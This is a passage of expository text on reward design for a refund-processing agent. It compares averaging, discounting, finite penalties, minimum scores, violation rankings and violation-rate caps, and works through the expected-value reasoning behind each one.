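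Replacing the total with a long-run average makes the problem worse, because the penalty for any single violation averages out to zero over an endless run. Discounting helps to some extent. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, it can earn at most 100 in discounted reward from any step onwards. A penalty above 100 therefore makes a violation that is certain to happen worse than doing nothing from that step on.

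Most actions only risk a violation, however, and the size of a finite penalty determines how much risk is worth taking. With a penalty of 101, an agent that earns 1 for each refund gains on average by processing a refund that has a 0.5% chance of causing an unapproved payment. If every refund carries a 2% chance, the agent loses on average each time, and its best policy is to process no refunds.

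With the minimum as the score, an agent that has broken the rule once scores 0 whatever it does next, so it has no incentive to avoid a second violation. The shop could instead rank agents by their number of violations and use completed refunds only to break ties. Each further violation would then count, but an agent that does nothing would rank above any agent with even a tiny risk of a violation. The shop could also set a maximum violation rate, such as one in 10,000 runs, and choose the agent that completes the most refunds without exceeding it. This accepts some violations, but completing more refunds cannot justify exceeding the limit.
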